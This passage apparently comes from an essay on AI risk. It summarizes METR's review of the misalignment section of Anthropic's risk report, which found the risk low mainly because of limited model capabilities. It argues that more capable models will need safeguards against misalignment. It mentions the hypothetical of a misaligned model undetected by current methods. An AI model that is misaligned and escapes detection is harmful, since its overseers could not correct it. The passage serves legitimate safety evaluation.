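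METR reviewed this part of Anthropic's report in October 2026. Its reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher. They reviewed only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could not examine the models' activations themselves.

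METR's conclusion therefore depended little on evidence about what the models represent. An argument from limited capabilities applies whatever a model's goals are, so nobody needs to know them. But the argument gets weaker as models become more capable, and developers will then need either safeguards that work against a misaligned model or much better evidence that the model isn't misaligned.
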